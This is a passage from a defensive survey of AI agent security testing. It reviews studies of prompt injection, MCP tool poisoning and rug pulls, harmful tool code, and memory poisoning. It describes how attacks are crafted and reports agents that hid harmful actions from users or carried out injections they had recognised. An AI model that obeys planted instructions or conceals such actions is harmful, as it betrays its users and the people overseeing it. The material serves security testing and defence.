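Real attackers learn from their failures, which the formula ignores. Jain and colleagues had models attack Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds for each attack. After one round, the success rate was between 0 and 1 per cent. After 15 rounds it was between 7.9 and 16.8 per cent and still rising. In a separate control on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. (The frontier models in these tests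 produced structured outputs and had no working tools, so the result concerns persistence rather than tool use.)

A one-shot chat test can understate risk simply because it is short. Giving the tester more attempts and letting her build on earlier replies would correct part of that underestimate without access to the agent.

### Two public competitions

Competitions involve far more human effort than most laboratory studies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to show each type of behaviour they targeted at least once.

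Participants could type an attack to the agent or plant it in material that the agent would read. Planted attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and typed ones 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent, and narrower for forbidden content, at 15.9 against 4.8 per cent. Both kinds of attack went to agents with tools, so these figures don't compare agents with chatbots. Participants also chose their own targets and methods, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that a red team that only typed attacks into the chat would have been using the less effective method.

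The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4 per cent. The paper calculates its rate per user session rather than per attempt, which probably explains most of the difference.

Gray Swan's next competition on agents dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had already published work on agent hijacking, helped with the method of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

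The attack had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the final reply concealed both the injection and the action. In one scenario, an assistant looking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

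Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the models took the harmful action, because an attempt counted as a success only if the reply also did not reveal it. Gemini took the harmful action in roughly 16 per cent of attempts, and in about half of those the reply did not reveal it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply did not reveal about a quarter of the harmful actions. A tester reading only the replies would have missed these actions, and could not have worked out one model's share from the other's.

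The total number of successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that more attempts will not necessarily achieve every goal. It faced about 12,000 attempts on 37 goals in the main rounds. If each attempt had had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they would have achieved about 30 of the goals, but they achieved 13. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, or attracted much less effort, so the formula for repeated attempts can overstate the danger to a particular target.

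The attackers also knew more than most outsiders would, because they could read the conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to trigger. But they had to succeed within a single turn, so they could not escalate over a longer exchange. Neither competition tried the same attacks on the same models without tools, so the results show how agents fail under attack but not how far off predictions from chat would have been.

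### The same model in different harnesses

Two agents with the same model can behave differently, which suggests that chat tests do not predict an agent's behaviour well. Several studies from 2026 kept the model fixed and changed the harness. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which participants wrote harnesses for gpt-oss-20b, the model that Wicaksono and colleagues had attacked. Attack success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between the defenders' harnesses. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 38.6 per cent of the time in another harness, OpenClaw.

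The harness can also change which attacks work best. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses, and attacks succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6 per cent in Nanobot. In OpenClaw, the most effective attacks generally came through skills, which are packaged instructions that the agent trusts as much as its system prompt. In Nanobot, hostile emails succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for attacks through skills.

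In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found an even sharper reversal among coding agents. They gave the agents project instructions that pointed to an untrusted source of software packages. When the source had a local address, a model caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in one harness, but the same model caught it in only 9 of 30 in another. When the source had an external web address, the model caught it in 0 of 10 runs in the first harness and 10 of 10 in the second. Neither harness was safer in both cases, and no single score for the model could have predicted both results.

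The choice of model can matter more than the choice of harness. *HarnessSafe* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol an overall score of 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI, a gap of 23 points. Within Claude Code, scores for different models ranged from 22.7 to 58.7, a gap of 36 points. Test results for models are therefore useful to buyers.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that harnesses make little difference. Gringras registered his hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses from six models. He put the same questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals to each model directly and through three harnesses. One harness ran the model in a loop with simple tools, and another had one agent criticise a second. Each changed average safety by less than one percentage point. The third split each question into parts for separate calls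 and lowered average safety by 7.3 points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the model was no longer answering the same question. Switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed most scores by 5 to 20 points even without a harness.

The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On the questions about flattery, splitting the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras's study also had no attackers, and the loop with tools offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The models used these tools in about a quarter of runs. The study is good evidence that adding more software around a model does not in itself make it unsafe, but it provides little evidence about an agent that can spend money and reads hostile email.

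### Accepting a task and completing it

Studies of agents can exaggerate danger by counting every accepted request as a success. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, asked coding agents based on seven models to write malicious programs in an empty workspace. The agents accepted 61 per cent of the requests. They produced harmful code for 58 per cent of all requests, code without syntax errors for 52 per cent, and code that ran to the end for only 27 per cent. Counting acceptances would have more than doubled the apparent number of working programs. The travel assistant might similarly obey a hostile hotel page but send the payment tool a malformed account number, so that no money moves. A failed program is less reassuring than a failed payment because an attacker with some skill may be able to repair it.

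Saha and colleagues nevertheless found that putting a model inside an agent raised attack success by a factor of 1.6 on average. In their logs, they found models that refused at first and then went ahead during later planning and tool use. A chat test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed this. When the workspace already contained one unfinished malicious file, the stronger models accepted almost every request to complete it, and attacks succeeded about 71 per cent of the time.

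### Understated or misplaced

Chat tests understate the risk for some models. GPT-4o in BrowserART and Qwen in Gupta and colleagues' study did much worse with tools than their refusals in chat would suggest. Brief tests also miss attacks that take several attempts to develop. But the gap varies too much between models and harnesses to correct chat scores by a standard amount. Applying Saha and colleagues' factor of 1.6 to Command R would move the estimate in the wrong direction, because that model made unsafe calls less often than it complied in chat.

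There is stronger evidence that chat tests misidentify where the risk lies. A model can refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools, and the most effective route of attack may change with the harness even if the model stays the same. A chat test usually gives no estimate of the risk from attacks planted in emails and web pages. A travel company that relied on chat results might spend its money on training its assistant to refuse rude or suspicious employees, when the larger danger was attacks planted in the hotel pages the assistant reads.

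Chat results are still useful, particularly when a model does badly. All five models that Gupta and colleagues tested were more likely to make an unsafe tool call in response to requests they had failed to refuse in chat. A company choosing a model for its travel assistant could reasonably reject one that often fails to refuse unsafe requests in chat, but it would need to test the assistant itself before trusting a model that does well in chat.

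## What tool definitions add that a chat test misses

Tool definitions influence an agent more constantly than any other part that the chat window hides. They are in the travel assistant's prompt before an employee types anything, and the model processes them again on every pass.

### An MCP exchange, step by step

Suppose the travel company adds a currency converter from an outside supplier. The supplier provides an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and the assistant's harness contains an MCP client that communicates with it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out the exchange. The client first sends a request called "tools/list". The server returns each tool's name, description and parameter schema, which can describe each parameter in words, such as "three-letter currency code". Optional annotations add details about how the tool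 behaves.

The harness copies all of this into the prompt, next to the company's own tool definitions. When an employee asks what a Lisbon hotel costs in pounds and the model calls the converter, the client sends the call to the server as a "tools/call" request. The server runs its code, which the model doesn't see, and the harness adds the server's response to the prompt.

The supplier therefore controls three pieces of text that the model reads. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), the tool's description matters when the model plans what to do, the parameter descriptions when it fills in the arguments, and the response when it processes the result. These stages overlap in practice. Both kinds of description are in the prompt from the start, so the converter's description can affect a call to the payment tool even if nobody asks for a conversion.

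MCP places few limits on tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, points out that descriptions are free text and that the protocol does not validate them. MCP also does not require servers to prove their identity. The specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, but it has no matching rule for descriptions. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse tool calls and that clients show users the arguments before sending them.

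### Attacks through tools

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's definition. A dishonest supplier might add to the converter's description that, for security reasons, all payments have to go through a certain account. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) recommend that a poisoned description state when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. The converter never has to run. When an employee books a hotel, the model calls the company's own payment tool and puts the supplier's account number in the payee argument.

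The supplier could also offer an honest description while the company reviews the converter, then replace it a month later, which security researchers call a rug pull. MCP allows a server's tool list to change. Servers that support change notices should send one when this happens, but a dishonest server can choose not to send it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision stopped servers from returning different lists to different connections and required each list to state how long clients may treat it as fresh. These rules make honest servers more predictable, but a dishonest server can ignore them. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares a new definition with the one it received before.

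One tool can imitate another because names need to be unique only within a single server. A second supplier could offer a tool with the same name as the company's payment tool and receive calls meant for the original. The specification advises clients to tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using the server's name as the identifier, because two servers may have the same name.

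Finally, a tool with an honest definition can contain harmful code. The converter might return the correct amount in pounds and also send any files it can reach to its supplier. The model has no chance to refuse, because the call it wrote was harmless. Attackers can also bypass the model through flaws in client software. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 vulnerability in mcp-remote, a client package, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted address during login.

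In each of these cases, the employee may read the same reply, that the room is booked and costs about 350 pounds. A chat tester who tries to talk the assistant out of its spending limit would miss all of these attacks. If she asks which tools it has, the model may name the converter but leave out the sentence about payments. If the harm is in the code, the model's answer cannot reveal it. If she tests the assistant before the supplier changes the description, even an accurate answer will soon be out of date.

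To find out how an assistant responds to a poisoned tool definition, a tester has to put one where definitions go. Pasting a suspicious description into the chat puts the text in the wrong part of the prompt, as pasting a hostile email does. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark in which such text arrives in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against the model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, these succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for instructions written specifically for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older instructions failed because they didn't state when to act.

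### How often poisoned definitions work

MCPTox was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a prompt that listed a real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

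Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average and 72.8 per cent of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. The most effective attacks kept the user's intended action but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 per cent of cases. The results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. They cover the calls that models wrote and don't show whether any call would have caused harm.

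Shaikh and Montaruli's study, which they are due to present at a workshop in November 2026, is more current and ran the tools. They tested 11 agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building a harness) and, as a twelfth set-up, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They ran every combination of these set-ups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 9,720 in total, over three days in July 2026.

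Each run connected the agent to an honest server with five working tools and to a malicious server with poisoned definitions. The agent could also read a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged whatever reached it. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9 per cent. The researchers repeated the full set of runs and got almost the same overall rate, although 6.5 per cent of the individual combinations had a different outcome.

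The 2,113 successes varied widely in severity. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, or 2.8 per cent of those with a verdict. In another 487, a request arrived without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made the harmful call but nothing arrived. Most of those calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded them, so nothing could have arrived. The true rate of theft under these conditions is therefore probably above 2.8 per cent, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

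| Model | Attack success rate, per scored run |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5 leaves out runs that the provider's content filter blocked. Counting all of them as successful attacks would raise the figure to 13.5 per cent, but this seems too harsh because a blocked run leaks nothing.

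Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. That no longer holds as a general rule. The newest Claude models resisted attacks far better than older ones, while attacks succeeded twice as often on Mistral Large 3 as on Mistral Large 2. But all 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar attacks, and those models might do worse against a supplier who invents a new one.

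Recognising an attack did not always stop the model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the prompt injection in words and then made the harmful call.

### What the framework changes

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups. The framework made more difference to individual models than these averages show. For a typical model, the highest and lowest rates among those nine set-ups differed by about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5.

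The other three frameworks had unusual attack success rates because of design choices unrelated to poisoned descriptions. AG2's rate was only 4.6 per cent because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model wrote. The rate was 34.4 per cent in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 runs before they reached a model. Attacks succeeded in 25 per cent of the other 492 scored runs, which is about the usual rate.

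Pydantic AI may be less unusual than this suggests. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. For five frameworks, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition, because the frameworks' own connectors would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two definitions. Some of those frameworks might have stopped some of these attacks by accident in ordinary use. A tester with architectural access can check what her own assistant does when two tools share a name.

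*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven finished applications, including Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline, nearly all with the same model. Five of the seven did not check tool definitions before passing them to the model. The same model produced different results in different applications, which shows that the application matters. The paper also concludes that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but its experiment can't compare the two because the model hardly varied. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both and found much larger differences between models.

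Those tests of frameworks had no employee to approve the calls, but a finished application may ask for approval. Huang and colleagues found that asking for approval protects users less than it might, because users of Claude Desktop and Cline have to scroll sideways to read long arguments in full. A user could therefore approve a call without seeing the stolen data in it.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, all of which rejected them. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application protects against changed definitions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain said its library is supposed to pass information on unaltered, and Microsoft said its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Each reply is reasonable for a supplier of one component, but the travel company, which assembles the components, cannot assume that any of these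 suppliers has checked the currency converter.

### Harmful code that the model never reads

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, compared attacks through text with attacks through code. The paper's current version covers models from 2026. It uses four sets of 200 attack cases: malicious instructions in tool results, malicious instructions in tool definitions, harmful code in skills, and harmful code in tools. Fu and colleagues ran them on eight models in eight harnesses and counted an attack as successful if the run met at least one of the attacker's goals. The table gives results for two models in two of the harnesses.

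| Model and harness | Text in tool results | Text in definitions | Code in skills | Code in tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in LangChain | 13.5% | 53.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 in OpenCode | 5.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in LangChain | 92.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 resisted most instructions in tool results but was much more vulnerable to instructions in tool definitions. A red team that only planted hostile emails and web pages would have overestimated its safety. Neither model resisted harmful code in tools. Attacks using harmful code were the most consistently effective across all models and harnesses, and the main exceptions came from agents that barely worked. The lowest success rate was 21.5 per cent, against Nemotron in the Hermes harness, which met only about 10 per cent of the requirements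 of its ordinary tasks in those runs.

Fu and colleagues assume that the user has already installed the malicious tool. The model calls it for its advertised purpose, and the tool's code then carries out the attack. A success rate of 100 per cent therefore mainly reflects how often the agent uses the tool, rather than how often the attack persuades the model, so a more cautious model would not help much.

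The rates are also higher than a first attempt would achieve, because an AI agent revised each attack up to 18 times against one of three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the researchers kept the most effective version. Those three models were also among the eight they tested, so their rates are probably inflated more than those of the other five.

Even a full record of tool calls can miss such attacks. In one example, an agent editing a document runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory that a later step deletes. The log shows only that the script ran, and the computer looks clean at the end. Fu and colleagues therefore also checked the relevant files and services throughout each run. With these checks, they detected harmful tool code in all 200 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, but with the log alone they detected it in none. For harmful code in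 skills, detection fell from 94.5 per cent with the checks to 7.0 per cent with the log alone. A red team with architectural access therefore needs to watch the machine the tools run on as well as read the traces.

Reading the code beforehand also works, at least on these cases. When a second agent inspected the code of tools and skills and repaired anything suspicious before each run, the success rate of attacks through tool code fell from 100 per cent to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to 1.5 per cent for GLM-5.2. The inspection made almost no difference to attacks through poisoned definitions, because those instructions were in the text rather than the code. A dishonest supplier could also hide harmful code better than these cases did, for example by having the tool download it later.

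Access to the code helps little if the reviewer overlooks it. As a comparison, Fu and colleagues asked another agent to judge finished runs, with the tool code in its workspace. It reported harm from tool code in only 10 per cent of the runs with the model Gemma 4, while the researchers' checks found it in 99 per cent. When the researchers put the code into the prompt, the same judging model reported harm in 92.5 per cent. The judging agent may often not have opened the relevant files.

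### What testers can read and what they have to run

A tester who reads the definitions might notice within an hour that the converter's description mentions payments, that the payment tool accepts any text as a payee, or that two servers offer a tool of the same name. Software can do only part of this reading. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions, mostly because they mentioned a related tool for a legitimate reason. It missed instructions written in other languages or phrased as company policy. Instructions in Chinese or German presented as a compliance requirement succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

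The company can detect changed definitions by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when it approves a tool and comparing it with a new hash each time the client fetches the list. A tester can check this by changing one word in a test copy of the definition and seeing whether the assistant still loads the tool. But the hash covers only the definition, so the comparison can't detect when a supplier that runs the converter on its own server replaces the code and leaves the description unchanged.

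Permissions are worth testing separately because they limit the damage from attacks that nobody detects. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends giving a server credentials only for what its tools need, separating reading from writing, and enforcing both somewhere the owner controls. It cites GitHub's set-up for automated agents, in which the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, and an approved list determines which tools an agent sees. If the travel company had given the converter credentials for the whole mailbox, a tester could find this in the settings even if the converter had never used them.

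She should also request the tool list with the assistant's own credentials. The Model Context Protocol lets servers vary the list based on the caller's permissions, so an administrator's account may show her tools that the assistant never receives, or a restricted test account may hide some of the assistant's tools.

The tester cannot tell from reading the definitions how the model will respond. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, the same definitions produced success rates from 0.4 to 49.7 per cent, depending on the model. She also has to make calls to find out whether the server enforces its own limits, since a schema may give a maximum payment that the code never checks. If the converter runs on the supplier's server, the company may not have its code, so she can only send it requests and watch the results. Even then, the tool may start to misbehave only after the test is over.

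### What an outsider can find out

One argument for testing from outside is that much of this information isn't secret. Agents often list their tools when asked, and a tester can automate the questioning. Huang and colleagues report that one public directory lists more than 18,000 MCP servers. A survey cited by Shaikh and Montaruli found that about 40 per cent of 7,973 remote servers required no authentication, so anyone who finds one of those can request its tool list. If the travel company uses a well-known public converter, an outsider can read the same definition, run her own copy and often read the code.

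Researchers can also examine public servers in bulk. Huang and colleagues summarise a study that found evidence of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers. Researchers would need to check such findings by hand before treating them as a count of malicious tools, because Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner raised false alarms on 7.2 per cent of honest descriptions.

Product access is sometimes enough to test whether an application is vulnerable to a poisoned tool definition. Users of Claude Desktop and similar applications can add their own MCP servers, so an outsider can write a poisoned tool, install it in her own copy and see how the application responds. Huang and colleagues tested applications this way. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't need any company's cooperation either, because the frameworks they tested are public.

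A chat test is much less useful for finding out whether one company's tools are safe today. The travel company's payment tool is private, and its employees probably can't add tools to the assistant. An outsider who asks the assistant about its tools may get an incomplete answer. Even if she identifies the converter correctly, she doesn't know which version the company approved, whether the supplier shows her the same tool list, or which credentials the converter holds. The company can check all three from its own records and a fresh copy of the tool list, which takes far less work than inferring them through chat.

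## Memory and attacks that take effect later

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory so that it influences later sessions. This content can remain after its source is gone, whereas a poisoned tool definition stops working when the company removes the tool. For example, taking down the hostile hotel page would not remove the attacker's account number from the travel assistant's memory, and the assistant may not send a payment to that account until the next trip to Lisbon.

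### The memory cycle

The assistant first reads something, such as an email claiming that the company now pays all hotel deposits through a certain account. Something must then trigger a write to memory, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four triggers. The email may tell the assistant to remember the account. The system prompt may contain a standing rule to save anything useful. The claim about deposits seems to fit that rule, so the attacker can make the email look like ordinary information and leave out any command. The harness may store a summary when the conversation grows too long or ends, and the summary may include the claim. Finally, the assistant may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes the payment to the attacker.

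Many memory systems rewrite what they save. The email might become a one-line note, "hotel deposits go to account X", which omits the source of the claim. When an employee asks for a hotel weeks later, the harness may retrieve the note, and the model may follow, ignore or question it.

The settings at each step affect how vulnerable the agent is to attack. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three storage formats. Agents that stored passages intact were the most vulnerable, followed by those that stored summarised notes. Agents that broke text into separate facts were the least vulnerable, apparently because this diluted the malicious content.

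How an agent saves and retrieves memories can matter even more. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves information more readily and puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Malicious instructions entered memory in 67 per cent of the tests on Hermes and 34 per cent of those on OpenClaw. Instructions that entered memory influenced a later session 65 per cent of the time in Hermes and 17 per cent in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent for Hermes and 5 per cent for OpenClaw. In some tests, the malicious instructions accompanied the user's request instead of arriving through a tool, so these figures are more useful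 for comparing the agents than for predicting how often real attacks would succeed.

Whom an attacker can harm depends on whether employees share the assistant's memory. If each employee has a separate memory, a dishonest employee who types false information into the chat corrupts mainly his own bookings. If the company pools memories so that everyone benefits from what the assistant has learned, he may be able to redirect a colleague's deposit. Deleting notes after thirty days limits how long an attack lasts, unless the assistant saves the account number again with each use.

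### Success at each stage

Three rates describe an attack through memory. The insertion rate is the share of attempts that put the malicious content in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks in which the system returns that content when it is in memory. The action rate is the share of those retrievals after which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose the rates for the travel assistant are 60, 50 and 40 per cent. The chance of harm in any one later task is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. If the tasks are independent once the memory is in place, the chance of harm at least once in ten later tasks is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 54 per cent. Insertion happens only once, and if it fails, all ten tasks are safe, so using 1 − 0.88¹⁰ would give too high a figure, 72 per cent. A test that ends with the first session would record none of this harm.

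A second assistant might have an insertion rate of 15 per cent, a retrieval rate of 100 per cent and an action rate of 80 per cent. Its chance of harm in one later task is also 12 per cent, but it differs from the first assistant in two ways that this figure doesn't show. Over ten tasks, its chance of harm rises only to about 15 per cent. However, it usually acts on instructions in its memory, so an attacker who found a better way to insert content would make it far more dangerous than the first.

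Independence is a strong assumption, because a note about Lisbon hotels may come up on every trip to Lisbon and never otherwise. In the extreme case, where a false memory affects either every task or none, the first assistant's chance of harm would stay at 12 per cent however many tasks followed.

In studies of memory, "attack success rate" can refer to different stages. Dash and colleagues use it for the insertion rate. Other researchers use it for harm in the session where the agent first reads the malicious text, or for harm in any session.

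### An attack by an ordinary user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can poison an agent's memory just by sending queries and reading the answers. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past queries and reuse them as examples. Suppose hospital staff share an assistant that looks up patient records, and a malicious user wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about patient A and appends text that leads the model to write "bridging steps", reasoning that connects A to B. The agent saves the exchange. He then repeats the question with less of the added text each time, until the saved record looks like an ordinary question followed by faulty reasoning. When a colleague later asks about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

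Dong and colleagues reported insertion rates above 95 per cent across all the agents and datasets they tested, and attack success above 70 per cent on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined the attack on a medical records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

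The agent retrieved the three records most similar to each question, and legitimate records now took those places. Raising the number of malicious queries from two to four made little difference. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent with Llama. But for GPT-4o-mini this setting probably returned everything in memory, since six legitimate and four malicious records make ten.

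Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult against a real hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is weak, since they tested only one pair of patients and one question, on older models. The total number of records probably matters less than how many legitimate ones resemble the victim's question, and a newly admitted patient would have few. Still, the experiment shows that tests that start with an empty memory can greatly overstate the danger.

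### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through 155 sequences of tasks. Each task took place in a new session, and only memory carried over. The tasks came from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark described earlier. In most runs, the researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. The table gives results for five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, on sequences whose tasks all came from one field, such as banking or travel.

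| Memory system | In memory after first session | Retrieved, share of all later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

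Mem0 and Graphiti have the same share of affected tasks for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and the malicious text often didn't survive this step. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its searches return relations between things and often left the text out. A company using Graphiti might therefore have a store full of malicious instructions that a change to its search settings could bring back. (Retrieval here is a share of all later tasks, so it already reflects failed insertions. The share of tasks affected is the product of the retrieval and action columns only.)

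In Letta's results, the outcomes of later tasks in the same sequence were far from independent. The malicious text affected 15 per cent of later tasks and 17 per cent of sequences. Every sequence had at least two later tasks, so if each task had carried an independent 15 per cent risk, at least 28 per cent of sequences would have been affected. Instead, the harm recurred often in a few sequences.

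Yang and colleagues also had a model improve the malicious text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. In Mem0, the attack's success rate in the session where the agent first read the text fell from 21 per cent to 10, but the share of later tasks affected rose from 8 per cent to 21. A red team that tested only the first session would have wrongly concluded that the improved text was safer. The researchers did not measure the effects of the description and the trial runs separately, so the gain doesn't show how much knowing the memory system helps an attacker.

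In another experiment, the agents had about 50 harmless conversations in memory before the attack and worked on tasks from all four fields. The attack affected between 0 and 5 per cent of later tasks. It affected none of Letta's, although Letta had been the most vulnerable system in tests with the improved text. The attack still affected 45 per cent of Memora's sequences at least once, because a small risk per task adds up over a long sequence.

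Malicious content also spread within memory. When an agent acted on a poisoned note, it could save a record of what it had done, which created another copy of the content. In A-MEM, about 40 per cent of the retrievals that contained malicious content included an entry that the system had written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note would not have removed these entries.

### False memories that wait for a related task

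In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker plants text in a document that leads the assistant to save a false fact about its user, such as a preference for sending exported files to a certain address. The attacker can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The researchers tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models, then ran separate experiments on retrieval and use.

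When the models controlled their own memory through a tool, GPT-5.5 saved 92 per cent of the false memories meant to influence later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's harness.

The models differed much less in the later stages. When a separate model chose which memories were relevant, the system retrieved the false memory for 94 to 98 per cent of tasks on a related topic and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. On related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60 per cent of the false memories it received, and the other models acted on 79 to 89 per cent. Across all stages combined, the attack's success rate on related tasks involving actions ranged from 3 to 66 per cent.

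Claude Sonnet 4.6 is good at not saving false memories but much less good at ignoring those already saved. A buyer who saw only an attack success rate of a few per cent could miss this and conclude that the model handles false memories safely. If the travel company switched to this model but kept the notes an earlier model had saved, the new assistant could act on false memories that it would probably not have saved itself.

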